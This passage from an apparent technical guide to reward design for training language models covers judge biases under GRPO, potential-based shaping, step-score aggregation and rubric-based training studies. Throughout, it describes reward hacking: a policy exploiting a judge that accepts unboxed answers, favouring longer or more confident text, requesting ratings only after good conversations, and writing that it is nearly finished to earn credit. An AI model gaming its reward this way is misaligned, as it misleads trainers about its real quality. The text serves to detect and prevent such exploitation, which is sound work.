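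User feedback comes from the people the agent is supposed to help, but few of them give any. If 90% of users are satisfied, and 5% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating, only 69% of the ratings will be positive. The trainer can still see improvement if these response rates stay constant, but an agent can also raise its score by asking for ratings only when a conversation has gone well.

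User ratings also miss errors that users can't see, such as a false figure in a convincing report. Each user usually sees only one attempt, so there is no group of attempts to provide a baseline, and the trainer has to predict the expected rating from similar requests. User feedback is therefore often more useful for testing another reward than as the reward itself.

### Judge errors that cancel and errors that don't

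Some of a judge's biases have no effect on GRPO. Write the score of attempt *i* at a prompt as

$$\tilde r_i=r_i+b+c f_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $r_i$ is the true quality, *b* is a bias that all attempts at the prompt share, $f_i$ is a feature such as length, *c* is the judge's preference for that feature, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. Subtracting the group's average gives

$$\tilde r_i-\bar{\tilde r}=(r_i-\bar r)+c(f_i-\bar f)+(\varepsilon_i-\bar\varepsilon)$$

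When a judge scores several attempts at the same task, subtracting their average score removes any bias that affects all of them equally. Asking the judge to score each attempt several times and averaging the results reduces the random error. If the judge prefers a feature that only some attempts have, that preference remains in the reward no matter how many attempts the trainer collects.

Suppose a 300-word answer has a true score of 0.5 and a 900-word answer has a true score of 0.3. A judge that adds 0.2 to both scores leaves the difference between them unchanged. But if the judge adds 0.05 for every 100 words, the scores become 0.65 and 0.75, and training reinforces the worse answer. A preference for confident claims can reverse the ranking in the same way. Even a bias that applies equally to all answers can do harm if scores have an upper limit, because a lenient judge that gives both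 answers full marks removes the difference between their scores.

A judge's bias also has no effect until some attempts differ in the feature it favors. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested a judge that accepted any mathematical answer that lacked the usual box. In one run, the policy began to exploit this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 unboxed answers. A policy that hadn't been primed for the pattern produced only 5 unboxed answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the judge.

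*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment that adds known biases to a judge to study how easily a policy discovers and exploits each one. A trainer can do something similar on a small scale by making finished answers longer or more confident and measuring how the score changes.

A model can exploit a judge without producing strange output. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models on grade-school mathematics using judges that were given no examples. The judges were easy to exploit, and the answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions, so searching the outputs for odd phrases would not have revealed the problem.

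### Rewards for intermediate steps

A judge can also reward individual steps. Suppose an agent gets 0.1 for each search that the judge considers useful and 1 for a correct final answer. Twenty useful searches and a wrong answer earn 2.0, while two useful searches and a correct answer earn 1.2, so training will favor the agent that keeps searching.

#### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping avoids this by paying for changes in a score instead of for events. Let the potential Φ(*s*) be any measure of how promising a state is, such as a judge's estimate of progress. The trainer adds this bonus to each step's reward:

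$$F_t=\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

If the episode ends in state $s_T$ and the trainer sets its potential to zero, the intermediate terms cancel in the discounted sum:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tF_t=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

All attempts at a task start from the same prompt, so they receive the same total bonus. The bonuses therefore can't change which attempt or policy is best. In the search example, the potential would be 0.1 times the number of useful searches so far. With γ = 1, each useful search still earns 0.1 immediately, but the agent loses the accumulated 2.0 when the episode ends.

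From step *t* onward, the shaping bonuses sum to −Φ(*s*ₜ), so the credit for a step is the later reward minus the potential of the state where the agent took that step. The potential is therefore a baseline, and a poor one adds noise but doesn't change the average gradient. With whole-episode credit, the bonuses sum to the same constant for every attempt and GRPO subtracts it, so shaping is useful only when credit is assigned to turns or steps.

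These guarantees depend on several conditions:

- The potential depends only on the current state or history, and the trainer uses the same γ for the bonuses and the rewards.
- The final potential is zero for every kind of ending, including timeouts. Otherwise an agent that runs out of time keeps its 2.0.
- The trainer uses one stored score as both the end of a step and the start of the next. A judge that reads the same text twice may give two different scores, and the terms then don't cancel.
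- The credit for a step includes all later bonuses. If it includes only the step's own bonus, an agent can earn credit by writing that it is nearly finished, because the later loss falls on another step.

#### The lowest score instead of the sum

Another approach is to change how the step scores combine. PURE, a method for training with process reward models, replaces the sum of the scores from a step onward with their minimum. Suppose a solution has four steps, and the third contains a mistake:

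| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | Minimum from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ten more steps with a score of 0.9 would add 9 to the sum but would not raise the minimum. The minimum also reflects that one wrong step usually invalidates a proof.

It is less suitable for agents, since a failed search or a broken test run is often a normal part of good work. False alarms are also more likely in longer episodes. If the scoring model wrongly gives a low score to 5% of good steps, 64% of faultless 20-step episodes will contain at least one such error. The model being trained may then learn to write fewer steps, or to combine several into one, so that fewer steps are scored.

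#### Feedback at the turn that failed

A judge's written comments contain more information than its score. In the experiment by Frans and colleagues, GRPO never learned three of the seven rules, such as including a table, because the agent didn't follow them often enough to earn a reward. Their method inserts a written hint just before the turn that broke a rule and computes the same model's probabilities with the hint in place. It then trains the model, on that turn only, to match those probabilities without the hint.

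The agent then followed those three rules 55% to 85% of the time, and its success rate on the programming tasks stayed at 33%. The method works only if the judge finds the right turn and the hint improves the agent's behavior. The researchers recommend testing whether each hint does so before using it.

### Evidence from independent judges

Advocates of rubrics argue that they extend reinforcement learning to work that no program can check, using criteria that people can read and correct. Gunjal and colleagues' best models achieved a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over models trained with a judge and no rubric. But GPT-4o-mini scored the answers in both training and this evaluation, so the gain may partly reflect that model's preferences. Their 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy because that science test is multiple-choice.

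*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how training depends on the judge. The researchers trained models of the same size with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but these scores were not used in training.

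With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. The researchers measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the previous checkpoint were rejected by the whole panel. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

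Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for content that was only implied, or accepted answers that matched the general topic but not the specific claim. Answers that met only part of a criterion made up 36% of the cases. Splitting compound criteria should prevent many of these mistakes, but a longer rubric makes a rule that requires meeting every criterion more fragile.

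The second problem was in the rubrics, and a better judge didn't solve it. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three-model panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content.

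*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal in medicine but not in every field. Two judges compared answers from the untrained model and the model trained with a weighted sum, without seeing a rubric:

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
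| Writing | 0% | 1% |

Both judges rated writing clearly better after rubric training. In medicine, the training made answers four times as long, and the key advice was sometimes hard to find. Cutting the answers by 42% didn't restore their appropriateness, so length alone didn't cause the decline. In science, the judges almost completely disagreed, so at least one of them is a poor guide to quality there.

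These results suggest that rubrics work better when a reader can judge an answer's quality from its text than when that quality depends on one correct decision. But the evidence is incomplete, because in both studies only models scored the trained models' answers. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. A blind comparison by physicians or other experts would be much more convincing.

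### Signs that training should stop

Researchers can't tell from the training judge's scores when a policy has begun to exploit the judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weaker judge, that judge's scores were still at or near their highest at the end of training, but the medical model's performance on HealthBench had peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

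As with an automatic check, the clearest sign that the model is exploiting the reward is that its training score rises while independent human scores on held-out tasks do not. At regular intervals, reviewers can compare answers from the current model and an earlier checkpoint without knowing which is which. With 200 pairs, the share in which reviewers prefer the current model has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a 60–40 preference but not a 52–48 one.

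Between these reviews, the trainer can use a second, stronger judge from a different model family. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has both judges score the same held-out answers every 20 steps. It tracks both the gap between their scores and the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects. A growing gap is a warning, although two judges with the same bias will miss the same problem.

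For tasks with known answers, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* gives a more precise rule. Every 10 steps, the paper measures the share of 200 answers that are wrong in a particular way but accepted by the judge. It counts exploitation as having begun when two consecutive measurements are at least 5 percentage points above the starting level. If the share starts at 10%, the difference between two measurements has a standard error of about 3 points, so requiring two in a row prevents many false alarms. A trainer could use the same threshold to stop a run.

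Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no second judge. The model answers questions with the rubric in its prompt, and the trainer compares how likely those answers are with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The measure takes little compute and can help detect when learning has stalled, but it can't reveal a flaw in the rubric because it only tracks how closely the model follows it.

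Other signs are easy to log. Answers may keep getting longer, or the model may make more factual errors while meeting more of the criteria that reward mentioning something. When several of these signs appear, the trainer should return to the checkpoint with the best independent score, rather than the one with the highest reward, and read the answers that the two judges scored most differently.

Restarting with the same reward would probably lead to the same result. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes two kinds of remedy. Its own method repairs defects in the rubric before training, while Rubric Dropout randomly omits some criteria at each step so that the rubric keeps changing. Rubric Dropout can't add a missing criterion, so if the rubric never penalized false claims, the trainer has to write that criterion first.
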